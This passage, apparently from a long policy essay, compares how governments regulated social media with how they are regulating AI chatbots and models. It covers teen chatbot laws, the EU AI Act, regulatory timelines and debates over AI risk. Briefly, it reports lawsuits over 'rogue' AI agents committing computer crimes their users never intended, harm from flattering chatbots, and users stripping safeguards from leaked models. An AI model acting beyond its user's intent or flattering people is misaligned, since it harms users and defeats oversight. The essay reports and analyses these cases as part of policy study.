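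These are the two largest school districts in the United States, so the limits affect many children. The limits address a different problem from SB 243, since schools worry mainly about whether pupils still learn to write and reason for themselves. Schools can also control only their own computers, so they can't stop a lonely pupil from using a chatbot on a phone at night.

### The European Union's early start

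The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk and included no duties for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Legislators added such duties during the negotiations, and the Act entered into force in August 2024, more than three years after the proposal. The Digital Services Act had taken 22 months. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

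| Duty | Original start | Present start |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, including exploiting vulnerabilities due to age | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling users that they are talking to AI | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and grading students | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

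Europe's early start gave it a rule that could apply to companion chatbots nine months before New York's duties began. But that rule, a ban on exploiting a child's age, covers only systems that seriously distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Like an American plaintiff, a regulator would find it hard to prove what a chatbot did to a particular teenager. The Digital Services Act may be more useful. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of the largest services in August 2026, so under the usual four-month timetable OpenAI must start assessing ChatGPT's risks to minors in December.

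### The dates for chatbots

| Rule | First public warning | Binding rule | Change in the product | Measured fall in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order against Replika | February 2023 | February 2023, under existing privacy law | Partial; the regulator still found the age checks deficient in 2025 | Not established |
| EU ban on exploiting age | February 2023 | August 2024, in effect from February 2025 | Not established | Not established |
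| New York and California laws | February 2023 | May and October 2025, with duties from November 2025 and January 2026 | From September 2025, starting with ChatGPT's parental controls | Not established |
| US federal law | February 2023 | None; bills pending | None required by Congress | Not established |

ChatGPT changed after about two and a half years, whereas Instagram took seven to introduce Teen Accounts. A child who was 13 at the time of the Italian order was 15 or 16 when California's duties began, so could still benefit from them. No measurable fall in harm has been recorded for chatbots, or for teenagers on social media.

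Counting in years also makes the response look better than it was, because chatbots spread faster than social media did. Most American teenagers were already using chatbots by the time any state's legal duties took effect. To act before the habit formed, a legislature would have had to pass a law in 2023, when the evidence consisted of a few tests and one regulator's order.

### Learning from social media, or recognising a familiar harm

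Jennifer King, the Stanford privacy researcher, thinks the Meta settlement has changed what AI companies can expect. She told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers would not get "5-7 years" to put off a strategy for children and teenagers, and had to be ready now. Good evidence supports her view. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents families in the social media cases, is also helping to run the ChatGPT cases. Attorneys general knew which consumer-protection claims to bring, and legislators could adapt the drafts they had on addictive features and parental controls. In their introduction to a 2025 essay by the AI developer Mandy McLean, Haidt and Rausch urged parents and lawmakers to restrict AI companions before they became as hard to remove from childhood as social media.

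The sceptical reading is that officials recognised a problem they already knew from social media. They acted quickly on teenage use, self-harm and compulsive use, with remedies designed for feeds, such as reminders, parental controls and age checks. They moved more slowly or backtracked where AI raised a less familiar problem. Colorado delayed its rules on automated decisions and then had to defend them in court, and the EU postponed its equivalent rules. If institutions had become better at handling new technology in general, these rules should have arrived sooner too.

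The chatbot cases were also easier for reasons unrelated to what institutions had learned. A grieving parent's testimony, backed by a transcript, is more persuasive than a correlation in a survey, and companies could not count on Section 230. Congress might have acted just as quickly on social media in 2010 if the harm had been as visible, but it still has not passed a chatbot law, which makes that doubtful. The reuse of lawyers and legal theories is better evidence of learning than speed alone. Legislators mostly learned from the social media cases how to accuse and regulate a company, since nobody had yet shown which of the remedies worked.

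The October lawsuits do contain one claim that the states' lawyers can't borrow from the social media cases. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states also complain about "rogue" agents, AI programs that carry out tasks for a user and may commit computer crimes the user never intended. Iowa has brought a separate count over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents, and the court will have to decide what a careful company would have done with a technology that hardly existed when Garcia sued.

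## How long each response took and what set the pace

New York's chatbot law came two years after a warning, which is quick by the standards of social media regulation. The table below sorts the main cases by how long a binding rule took, with the years since the first credible warning in brackets. These figures are differences between calendar years, so any of them could be off by almost a year.

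| Harm and place | First warning | Binding rule | Changed behaviour | Measured fall in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for watching TikTok Lite, EU | 2024 | Already in force | 2024 (0) | Not measured |
| Apps' access to friends' data, US | 2012 | 2012 (0) | 2018 (6) | Not established |
| Hate speech, Germany | 2015 | 2017 (2) | 2018 (3) | From 2018 (3), small, in one study |
| Phones at school, France | 2016 | 2018 (2) | Not established | Not established |
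| Chatbots for teenagers, New York and California | 2023 | 2025 (2) | 2025 (2) | Not established |
| Scam advertisements, EU | 2018 | 2022 (4) | Inadequate, in the Commission's preliminary view | None |
| Teenagers and feeds, EU | 2017 | 2022 (5) | 2023 (6), optional feed only | Not established |
| Teenagers, Britain | 2017 | 2023 (6) | Not established for feeds | Not established |
| Teenagers, US state laws | 2017 | From 2023 (6), many blocked | Varies by state | Not established |
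| Teenagers, Australia | 2017 | 2024 (7) | 2025 (8), partial | Not established |
| Phones at school, Florida | 2016 | 2023 (7) | 2023 (7) | Small, disputed gains in marks |
| Teenagers, Meta's settlement with US states | 2017 | 2026 (9) | Due in stages to 2027 | Not established |
| Intimate images, US | 2014 | 2025 (11) | From 2015 (1), voluntary | Not established |
| Ranking that rewarded anger, Facebook | 2019 | None | 2020 (1) | 2020 (1), in company data |
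| Incitement, Myanmar | 2014 | None | 2018 (4) | Unknown |
| Teenagers, US Congress | 2017 | None after 9 years | 2024 (7), voluntary Teen Accounts | Not established |

Five of the rules respond to the same warning about teenagers, and they took five to nine years. Only three rows show any measured improvement, and in one of those the improvement was measured with Facebook's own data.

The wait for a law could be long even when parliament passed it quickly. Australia passed its account ban in eight days, but it did so a year after Britain finished its Act, which took much longer to pass.

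### How much depends on the starting date

People who study older hazards have also had to decide when a warning became credible. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the first warnings about a series of hazards and traces what people did with the information. It puts the first clear warning about asbestos in 1898. For CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, it chooses 1974 but concedes that some would argue for an earlier date. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, 13 years after the 1974 warning, so a lag of five to nine years is not unusually long.

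For teenagers, the count starts in 2017, when Twenge's article was published. Molly Russell died the same year, and *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) uses the inquest into her death to show how far science had fallen behind. The count could also reasonably start in 2012, when Facebook reached a billion users and young Americans' mental health was already getting worse, or in 2021, when Facebook's research leaked. The table gives the number of years from each date to a binding rule.

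| Clock starts in | EU's Digital Services Act (2022) | Meta's settlement with US states (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 10 | 14 |
| 2017 | 5 | 9 |
| 2021 | 1 | 5 |

The Commission proposed the Act nine months before the leak, so the leak can't have prompted it, though the EU looks fast if we count from then. The EU's rule came four years before the American one whatever starting date we use. The starting date therefore matters little when comparing two institutions that faced the same harm, but it largely determines whether either was late.

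### Rules before proof, and the use of leaks

Most of these governments acted before anyone had shown that their remedy worked. School phone bans had some early evidence behind them, but Australia's account ban, the EU's risk assessments and California's break reminders for chatbots had very little.

Orben and Matias think governments should sometimes act this early, but should test remedies while researchers are still studying the harm. According to the University of Cambridge, they propose a "minimum viable evidence" system, in which panels of experts or members of the public decide how much evidence justifies starting a trial. If a company obstructed research, the panel would require less evidence, which would remove the company's incentive to withhold data and then complain that the case against it is unproven.

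Governments that acted early seldom introduced their rules in a way that tested whether they worked. Applying the rules in some places a few months before others would have given researchers a comparison group with little extra effort, though some children would have waited longer for the rules to cover them.

Leaked internal documents sped up the American response more than any other country's. Within five months of the 2021 leak, states began investigating Meta and senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act. But the documents didn't get the bill through Congress, and Germany had passed its hate speech law four years before the leak. A leak seems to help most when a court needs proof of what a company knew.

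### What the quick responses had in common

Rules that didn't depend on the platforms, such as school phone bans, worked sooner. But Florida still took seven years to pass its law, so not depending on them saved time only once the state had decided to act.

Responses also came faster when one body could decide alone. Italy's data protection authority didn't need a parliament's approval to stop Replika from processing users' data, and Facebook didn't need anyone's permission to stop rewarding anger. A federal law in the United States needs the approval of both chambers of Congress and usually the president. Political scientists call each stage at which opponents can stop a measure a veto point.

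Government responses to the Christchurch attack show how much a government's circumstances matter, even when the harm and the companies are the same. In March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Gorwa's *The Politics of Platform Regulation* uses interviews and internal government papers to compare how Australia and New Zealand responded.

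Australian ministers met the companies on 26 March and seemed ready to accept a voluntary code. But Parliament's last sitting before an election was nine days away, and they decided to legislate. The bill spent about two minutes in the Senate. The opposition complained that it had not seen the text but voted for the bill. Twenty days after the attack, Australia had a law under which companies could be fined up to 10 per cent of annual turnover for failing to remove such videos quickly.

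New Zealand had no election that year, and its officials doubted that such a small market could force the companies to obey. "It's just that we don't have a big stick," said Paul Ash, who led the work. The government instead negotiated the Christchurch Call, a voluntary agreement that other governments and the largest companies joined two months after the attack. The Call led to changes in the industry body that helps companies recognise and block known terrorist videos. Gorwa thinks New Zealand may have achieved more than Australia did, but his study can't show whether that's true, because it covers how governments make rules rather than what the rules achieve. Both countries had an unusually easy case, because hardly anyone defended the video and the companies' own rules already banned it.

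Constitutional protections for speech can undo a law that was passed quickly. Texas passed its law against removing users' political posts eight months after Twitter suspended Donald Trump in January 2021. Gorwa explains that state legislators were getting around the deadlock in Congress. Three years after the law passed, the Supreme Court sent the case challenging it back to the lower courts. France also ran into constitutional limits when it tried to copy Germany's hate speech law.

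Most of the rules for teenagers are in the slower half of the table, while Germany's hate speech law, which mainly concerned adults, took two years. Sympathy for children made bills hard to oppose in public but did not settle what the bills should require.

### Three explanations for the delays

Governments may have been slow because they didn't know enough. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) links the shortage of concrete proposals to researchers' failure to agree on how social media causes harm. This fits the United States in 2023, when the National Academies committee, based on the evidence it had, advised against broad restrictions.

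Lack of knowledge explains the nearly empty last column of the table much better than it explains when the rules arrived. Neudert (2025), in *A Decade of Regulating Tech Giants*, drew on 93 interviews about regulation in Germany, Britain and the United States, and found that German politicians could not even learn how many moderators the companies employed in the country. Their anger at being refused became a reason to legislate. Australia banned teenagers' accounts while researchers were still arguing about the harm.

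A second possible explanation, that governments lacked power over the companies, doesn't explain the difference in pace. Neudert divides that power into information, legal authority, money and expertise. All three governments were short of information and expertise, and all three kept the authority to make rules, yet Germany took two years, Britain six, and Congress has still not passed a general law. Market size doesn't explain the difference either, since France has about as many social media users as Germany.

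The companies had ways to slow a government down. British officials told Neudert that platforms kept steering the discussion towards content that was harmful but legal, the most contentious part of the bill. Ministers eventually dropped that part for adults. In *On moving fast and breaking things . . . again*, Napoli and Adi blame the failures of social media governance partly on the lack of a dedicated regulator. Australia had one from 2015 but went nine years without an age limit, so a regulator may be more useful for carrying out a decision than for prompting one.

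The companies' power is clearer after a rule exists, because a government can pass a law without their help but usually needs their engineers and records to make it work. According to the FTC, Facebook kept sharing friends' data for years after the agency's first order. In late 2026, X was still working on giving researchers the access that European law requires.

Disagreement about harm best explains why rules on teenagers came slowly. Germany avoided much of that argument because its law enforced offences already in the criminal code. American legislators had no comparable list of offences covering posts that make a teenager anxious. Chatham House (2024), a British foreign-policy institute, traces American hesitancy about regulating platforms to the country's free-market and free-speech traditions.

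Some people deny that there is much to fix. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that most critics are unhappy because the platforms' business model is working. *Lessons from past technopanics for current social media debates*, from the American Action Forum, describes a cycle in which people take alarm at a new product and then learn to live with it. If so, slow legislation gives people time to adapt. But if heavy use is unsafe for a substantial minority of teenagers, as the evidence suggests, delay leaves them at risk for longer.

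Agreement alone wasn't enough to produce rules quickly. Few people defend scam advertisements or the publication of intimate images without consent, yet the rules against them took four and eleven years, respectively. Governments also needed a reason to act promptly. Gorwa finds that crises and elections often gave them one, as they did in Australia after the Christchurch attack. In the United States, the remaining dispute is less about whether teenagers are suffering than about what the government may order a company to do with lawful speech, so better studies of teenagers' mood won't resolve it.

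### Where Collingridge's dilemma fits

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem that seems to make late regulation almost inevitable. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's remedies included keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies whose flaws people can correct later.

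The dilemma doesn't apply equally to every technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that a new machine may cause a familiar kind of harm. If regulators already know what soot does to lungs, they don't have to wait for a new engine's soot to harm people before they act. The article treats the effects of smartphones and social media on adolescents as a harder case, because they depend on how people behave once they have the product.

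Teenagers' use of ranked feeds fits the dilemma fairly well. Good experiments came about a decade after the feeds spread, and by then many students stayed on TikTok only because everyone else was there. But the software never became hard to change. Facebook could still stop rewarding anger when it had well over a billion users, though people's habits and the company's reliance on their attention had become harder to change.

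The TikTok Lite case shows one way to avoid the problem. The Commission intervened while the app was still new. It didn't have to prove that the rewards were addictive, because the law already required TikTok to assess such risks before launching the app.

Myanmar doesn't fit the pattern at all. The danger was known by 2014, when few people in the country were online, and hiring a few dozen more reviewers then would have cost Facebook very little.

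## Arguments over what the episode implies for AI

Most people who compare AI with social media agree that governments responded slowly to social media, but they disagree about what that means for AI. Some expect institutions to fail again, with less time to recover. Others think AI will change society slowly enough for institutions to adapt, or worry more about governments acting too early than too late.

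The comparison is closer than most historical analogies because recommender systems are AI. Appel (2024) points out in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* that feeds and chatbots both learn patterns from data, and that even experts often can't explain a particular result. The campaigner Tristan Harris called the software behind social media a "narrow misaligned AI" in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post. Governments have therefore spent years trying to regulate one kind of AI. But that AI did not cause all of social media's harm, since Facebook made college students' mental health worse before it had a news feed. Recommender systems also only rank content, while a modern model can write software, answer medical questions and keep a lonely teenager company.

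### The case for expecting another failure

Harris and the designer Aza Raskin co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group. They gave the best-known version of the pessimistic argument in a talk just before OpenAI released its model GPT-4. In the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), they call social media humanity's "first contact" with AI and conclude that humanity lost. Large language models are the second contact. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

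1. A technology that gives its owners power starts a race to deploy it, which no company can stop alone.
2. Wide deployment entangles the technology with things people depend on, such as friendships, news, elections and the economy.
3. Entanglement makes the technology much harder to regulate.
4. Nobody coordinated the social media companies before this happened, and AI companies are now in the same kind of race.

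They concluded that AI would end as badly unless companies and governments agreed to slow its public release. They wanted AI companies to have to show that a product was safe before releasing it, but did not ask anyone to stop research, according to The Singju Post's transcript.

Meta's settlement with the states fits the claim about a race, because Meta agreed to the strictest limits on teenagers' time only if its rivals did too. But companies sometimes acted alone, as when Facebook stopped rewarding the angry emoji and Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s. Facebook's change didn't reduce activity and Character.AI was already facing lawsuits, so competition seems to limit how much companies will give up voluntarily but not to prevent every improvement. Harris said in another Center for Humane Technology podcast that AI companies are racing for technological dominance and that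 many of them aren't yet profitable. If he is right, unhappy advertisers may restrain them even less than they restrained Facebook.

The claim about entanglement is also partly right, as the experiment with TikTok users suggests. Entanglement made regulation harder but not impossible, since the EU passed its strictest law long after social media had become part of daily life.

Harris and Raskin overstate the harm social media has done. They blame it for shortened attention spans, polarisation and the "breakdown of democracy", among other things. The experiments found small average effects on mood and mixed effects on political attitudes. Harris and Raskin's argument doesn't depend on such large harms, because institutions can also respond too slowly to moderate ones.

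In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI That We Made with Social Media*, Sanders and Schneier (2024) blame social media's harms on five features: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly. They argue that AI has the same features. With advertising, for example, most people have learned to scroll past ads in search results, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a chatbot recommended a toaster because it was good or because the manufacturer had paid. Sanders and Schneier say the biggest mistake with social media was to leave it unregulated, so governments should regulate AI before a few companies become dominant.

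Some of the five features carry over better than others. A chatbot's answer normally reaches one person, so it can't go viral unless someone posts it elsewhere. In 2023, researchers at Indiana University found more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write their posts. Lock-in also works differently. Someone who leaves a chatbot loses an assistant that knows their habits, so a law that let users take their data to a competitor, which Sanders and Schneier recommend, could solve much of the problem. It would do less for Instagram users, who would still lose touch with the friends they left behind there.

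Sanders and Schneier argue that it is "not too late", because this time people know what to expect. But they also say it is easy to imagine the United States acting no faster on AI than it did on social media. Their essay is more convincing as advice to governments than as a prediction of what they will do.

Napoli and Adi attribute the failure to government, which they criticise for not creating a dedicated regulator, treating innovation as the main goal and relying on companies to regulate themselves. They think all three mistakes are relevant to generative AI, where the stakes may be higher. The evidence is strongest for their criticism of self-regulation, since Meta abandoned its American fact-checking programme as soon as the political pressure changed.

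AI companies began with even less detailed public rules. In December 2025 Carozza and Nossel compared Meta's roughly 80 pages of rules for social media posts with just over three pages for its AI. Page counts are a crude measure, because companies also train their models to refuse dangerous requests. But as Appel notes, users often can't see this kind of moderation. Unlike someone whose post disappears from Facebook, a chatbot user may not know there is anything to appeal, because they may never learn that the company steered the answer.

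### The case for guarded optimism

Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism doesn't depend on governments having handled social media well. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades.

They assume that a new AI capability affects society only after someone builds it into a product and people use it. The most important uses also require organisations to retrain staff, change how they work and satisfy regulators, all of which takes time. Institutions can intervene at each of these stages. They therefore argue that society can keep control of AI without drastic measures, even if the technology improves quickly.

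*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites social media mainly as a warning against relying on predictions. It points out that AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the manipulation of elections by AI that many people expected had not happened. It recommends that governments prepare for surprises by becoming better able to withstand harm and recover from it.

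In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why the Meta Verdicts Are a Big Deal*, recorded after the 2026 verdicts, Harris says that he and Raskin foresaw the harms of social media in 2013 from the companies' incentives. Anyone who knew that platforms earned more when people stayed longer could have predicted features designed to keep them there. But it was much harder to predict which users would suffer and how badly, and researchers still disagree about that. A regulator can restrict autoplay knowing only that it is designed to keep people watching, while a plaintiff seeking damages needs to know who was harmed and how badly.

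The optimists' premises fit medicine well. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12 per cent of doctors said they had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Doctors also worked under malpractice law, professional codes and device regulation long before AI arrived, while social media had few such constraints. But the premises fail for teenagers, who can use chatbots with just a phone and without any organisation's approval.

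A more general weakness is that a long chain of steps gives institutions opportunities to act, but they may not take them. Congress had nine years to pass a general law protecting teenagers on social media. The optimists' case depends largely on institutions using the time they have, and the social media record is direct evidence of whether they do.

Narayanan and Kapoor now emphasise this weakness themselves. In his 2025 slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan summed up society's preparations for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track". A year later, he and Kapoor described governments' efforts on resilience as "underwhelming". They blamed a build-up of veto points and excessive procedure in the United States, some of the same obstacles that held up the Kids Online Safety Act.

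In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) called institutions an important source of stability that nevertheless needs "serious reforms". They reject the idea that superintelligent AI will overwhelm institutions, but they also criticise people who want to protect existing institutions from any change. In drug development, one of their examples, AI may find promising drugs quickly but clinical trials take years, so they ask how regulators could speed up testing.

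The two camps have moved closer on this point. In April 2026 Harris called for "self-improving governance", according to The Singju Post (2026). He and Kapoor still disagree about how much time there is for reform, but neither expects institutions in their current form to cope with AI.

Carozza and Nossel base their more cautious optimism on what the platforms learned. They think the platforms have gradually shown that content moderation can reduce harm while leaving room for free discussion, and that AI companies could copy what worked. But by their own account, scandals over elections, mental health and genocide forced the platforms to learn. AI companies could apply those lessons without repeating the scandals, provided they have a reason to.

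### The fear of hasty or misdirected rules

Some writers worry that governments will overcorrect. The think tank ITIF asks in the title of a 2025 essay whether AI regulation will avoid past mistakes "or just make different ones". Kapoor and Narayanan make this argument in detail in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026).

They call a government intervention extraordinary if it has some of three features: it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, it restricts people other than those who would cause the harm, or it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They think such an intervention can be justified, but that it needs a stronger justification the more of these features it has.

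They mainly oppose attempts to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. A ban on releasing dangerous models would therefore delay their spread by a few months at most. To extend the delay, a government would have to license new models, restrict downloadable ones and perhaps control where researchers could work. The public would live under these restrictions permanently in return for temporary protection.

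Kapoor and Narayanan give two historical examples. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some, because it feared that criminals would use encryption. Encryption now protects online banking. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

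Encryption is a convenient example for their case because its benefits turned out to be enormous. They acknowledge that society has accepted stronger government powers in other cases, such as surveillance after terrorist attacks with dynamite. They also accept that government action might have reduced the damage from early internet attacks, so a good outcome under light regulation doesn't show that light regulation was the best choice.

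Social media regulation gives more reason to worry about misdirected rules than about hasty ones. Some untested remedies had side effects, such as extra suspensions after phone bans and the risk that hackers would steal identity documents collected for age checks. But more often, rules had little measurable effect on the harm they were meant to reduce.

Many possible AI rules are also much milder than a ban on releasing models. The privacy blog TeachPrivacy argues that the law can set design standards for AI without micromanaging, as it does for cars. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves support requirements for transparency and audits. Their objection to extraordinary measures is therefore no reason to oppose most of the chatbot laws states have passed.

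### When a late response is good enough

Optimists can point to cases where a late response worked. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites and search engines offline. The attacks did billions of dollars of damage. Software companies then improved their browsers and operating systems, fixed flaws faster and paid people to report new ones, and the internet recovered.

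That history is reassuring only about harms from which people can recover. Raskin, who helped invent infinite scroll and testified at the New Mexico trial, said experts there kept describing Meta's safety measures as "too little, too late", but he still hoped that court-ordered design changes could do some good. He is probably right about teenagers who are losing sleep, because a rule that arrives nine years late can still help everyone who uses the app afterwards, even though it can't restore the sleep the first users lost.

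Delay has a different effect when the possible harm is a catastrophe. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that terrorists have a 1 per cent chance each year of using AI to cause a devastating epidemic until governments introduce an effective safeguard. A two-year delay then carries a risk of about 2 per cent, and a nine-year delay a risk of about 8.6 per cent. Even with the longer delay, there is a more than 90 per cent chance that no such epidemic happens. People would then probably conclude that governments had acted in time, although they had only been lucky. A good outcome is therefore weak evidence that the response was fast enough.

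Gradual harms can be irreversible. A country could lose its free press over ten years and be unable to rebuild it, while a cyberattack that cuts off electricity for an afternoon may do no lasting damage. A gradual harm gives institutions more warning, but the warning helps only if they act before the damage becomes permanent.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose strengthening defences before an attack. For example, governments could reduce the risk of biological attacks by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, which would work whether or not an attacker had used AI. The proposal is sensible, but it requires governments to pass laws and spend money before the harm occurs. In the social media record, only the TikTok Lite case clearly shows a regulator using an existing rule to stop a product before it spread widely.

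### Whether AI is spreading faster

Harris and Raskin illustrated the speed of AI with a chart of how long products took to reach 100 million users. Facebook took four and a half years, Instagram two and a half, and ChatGPT two months. Narayanan and Kapoor called this comparison misleading. They argued that a social network starts slowly because it is of little use until a person's friends join, whereas ChatGPT was useful from the first day. They also argued that ChatGPT's growth in its first two months mostly reflected curiosity, and pointed out that it had apparently only doubled its users, to 200 million, a year later.

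Later growth has weakened that reply. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. It passed a billion weekly users in less than four years, whereas Facebook took more than eight to reach a billion monthly users. Google's Gemini app had also passed 1 billion monthly users by October 2026, according to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Far fewer people were online when Facebook began, which makes AI's growth look faster by comparison, but the early enthusiasm for AI clearly did not fade.

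Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger objection is that counting users doesn't show how much they use AI or what they use it for. According to figures in Narayanan's slides, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If AI makes people 25 per cent more productive during those hours, it raises overall productivity by less than 1 per cent. These figures are from before ChatGPT passed a billion users, so the share of hours is probably higher now, but the difference between how many people use AI and how much they use it still matters.

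Another of their examples shows that adoption can also rise suddenly. For almost a year after OpenAI introduced "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, less than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. OpenAI then released GPT-5, which switched to them automatically when a question seemed to need it, and use rose dramatically. Users didn't have to learn anything new because the company had changed the default. Companies that run feeds can change what people see in the same way.

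How much time institutions have therefore depends on the kind of harm. Job losses may come slowly because businesses take years to reorganise. Emotional dependence on a chatbot can develop as soon as a teenager has the app. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that criminals don't have to wait for organisations to go through slow change. *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn From the Techlash*, a Tech Policy Press piece by someone who has worked on safety at TikTok, warns that AI is compressing decades of adoption into months. That is plausible for consumer apps and some kinds of misuse, but not for hospitals.

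### Who can be made to act

Social media regulators had to deal with only a few important companies, because people wanted to be where their friends were. Consumer chatbots are also concentrated in a few companies, so a rule that binds OpenAI and Google reaches a large share of the teenagers who use chatbots. But regulators can't control misuse through a few companies, because people can also run models themselves. Harris and Raskin described how, in early 2023, a language model that Facebook had meant only for researchers leaked onto the internet within days. Someone who has downloaded such a model can remove its safeguards and run it on a private computer, where no parental control or age check applies.

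Liability should work faster for AI than it did for social media, at least where there is a company to sue. Carozza and Nossel report that legal experts largely agree Section 230 won't protect chatbots the way it protects platforms, and warn that irresponsible companies could face "paralyzing legal claims". That prospect gives AI companies a reason to be careful now, which social media companies lacked for most of their history.

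But lawsuits normally follow an injury, and a company can't pay more than it owns. If an AI system caused a trillion dollars of damage, a lawsuit would threaten its owner no more than if the damage were just enough to bankrupt the company. Liability is therefore better suited to harms that resemble those of social media than to catastrophes.

Public alarm also came earlier for AI than for social media. Sanders and Schneier recall that people celebrated social media in the early 2010s for its role in democratic uprisings, while chatbots attracted complaints within months. Alarm helped states pass chatbot laws about two years after the first warning. But it has not produced agreement in Congress, and it can draw attention to the wrong danger, as happened with the early focus on AI and elections.

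AI also arrived when some countries already had regulators for online services. The European Commission could put ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act without waiting for a new law. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, still has no equivalent regulator, so the optimists' case on this point is weaker there than in Europe.

### Rivalry between states, and AI inside institutions

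Governments treat AI as a source of economic and military power, so they have more reason to worry about slowing their own companies than they did with social media. Social media regulation raised a milder version of this problem when the United States threatened tariffs over European rules. Harris and Raskin responded to the concern about slowing American companies in 2023, arguing that uncontrolled deployment would weaken American society and so help China. They also argued that a slower release would delay Chinese companies, because those companies copied American models, and that China's government thought large language models were too hard to control and so did not want them released to the public.

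Part of this answer is out of date, because Chinese companies have since released many powerful models of their own. If the United States slowed its releases now, China would have less need to slow down with it. Rivalry still leaves room for some safeguards, such as rules on how chatbots talk to children, which have little effect on military power. But limits on the strongest models might put a country behind if its rivals refused to adopt them, so rivalry is likely to delay rules most where the possible harms are greatest.

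AI may also affect the institutions that are supposed to regulate it. *Systemic Risks*, by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes how recommender systems influence culture and politics, and therefore which AI rules governments pass. On this view, social media has already changed the conditions under which governments respond to AI. The experiment on X's feed, which made some users more conservative in their policy priorities, offers some support, though nobody has traced such an effect to a vote on AI regulation.

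General-purpose AI could affect institutions more directly than social media has. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) examines how social and political institutions might fail as they come to rely on such systems. For example, a regulator that used an AI company's model to assess that company's reports could miss whatever the model missed. Regulators never used ranked feeds to do their work, so the history of social media provides little evidence for estimating this risk.

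AI can also make regulators and researchers more capable. Piccardi's experiment on X used a language model to score posts, which would otherwise have required many human readers. Kapoor and Narayanan want schools, hospitals and small government agencies to use AI to find weaknesses in their own computer systems. Narayanan's slides describe a choice for governments between "hasty adoption" and "runaway bureaucracy". Officials may make mistakes on a large scale if they adopt AI carelessly, but they may fall further behind the companies they regulate if they refuse to use it.

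### How far one episode should move a belief

An example with illustrative numbers shows how much difference these arguments make. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that institutions will adapt to AI in time, and then learns how they handled social media. This person's standard for social media is that binding rules should have changed teenagers' default feeds within seven years of the first credible warning, and institutions did not meet it.

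If institutions adapt to AI in time in 50 of 100 equally likely worlds, the starting probability is 50 per cent. Institutions that can handle AI would probably have done better with social media, but they might still have failed for special reasons, such as Section 230. Suppose they missed the standard for social media in 25 of the worlds where they adapt to AI in time and in 45 of the worlds where they don't. Because they did miss it, only those 70 worlds remain possible. Institutions adapt in time in 25 of the 70, so the probability should fall to 36 per cent.

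This calculation treats social media as a fully relevant test. Suppose instead there is only an even chance that it is relevant. If it is irrelevant, institutions are as likely to have missed the standard in one group of worlds as in the other, say in 35 of each 50. Averaging the two possibilities gives 30 worlds in one group and 40 in the other where institutions missed the standard, so the belief falls only to 30 in 70, or 43 per cent.

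The standard matters as much as the relevance. The table repeats the calculation for a stricter standard and a more lenient one.

| Standard for "in time" | Result for social media | Chance of that result if institutions will adapt to AI in time | Chance if they won't | New belief, fully relevant | New belief, half relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules before most teenagers use the product | Missed | 90% | 98% | 48% | 49% |
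| Rules that change default feeds within seven years | Missed | 50% | 90% | 36% | 43% |
| A binding rule within ten years | Met, except by Congress | 90% | 60% | 60% | 55% |

Missing the strictest standard hardly changes the belief, because even good institutions would usually miss it. Under the most lenient standard, the same history is a reason for optimism. Two people who agree on every date can therefore change their beliefs in opposite directions if they use different standards. The table starts from 50 per cent for every standard to isolate the effect of the evidence, though a realistic starting belief would be lower for a stricter standard.

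Repeating the calculation for every country would be a mistake. Five of the rules on teenagers and social media are much closer to one piece of evidence than to five, because they followed the same warning and concerned many of the same companies, and governments also copied one another. Someone who treated them as five independent failures to meet the seven-year standard would cut their belief from 50 to 5 per cent.

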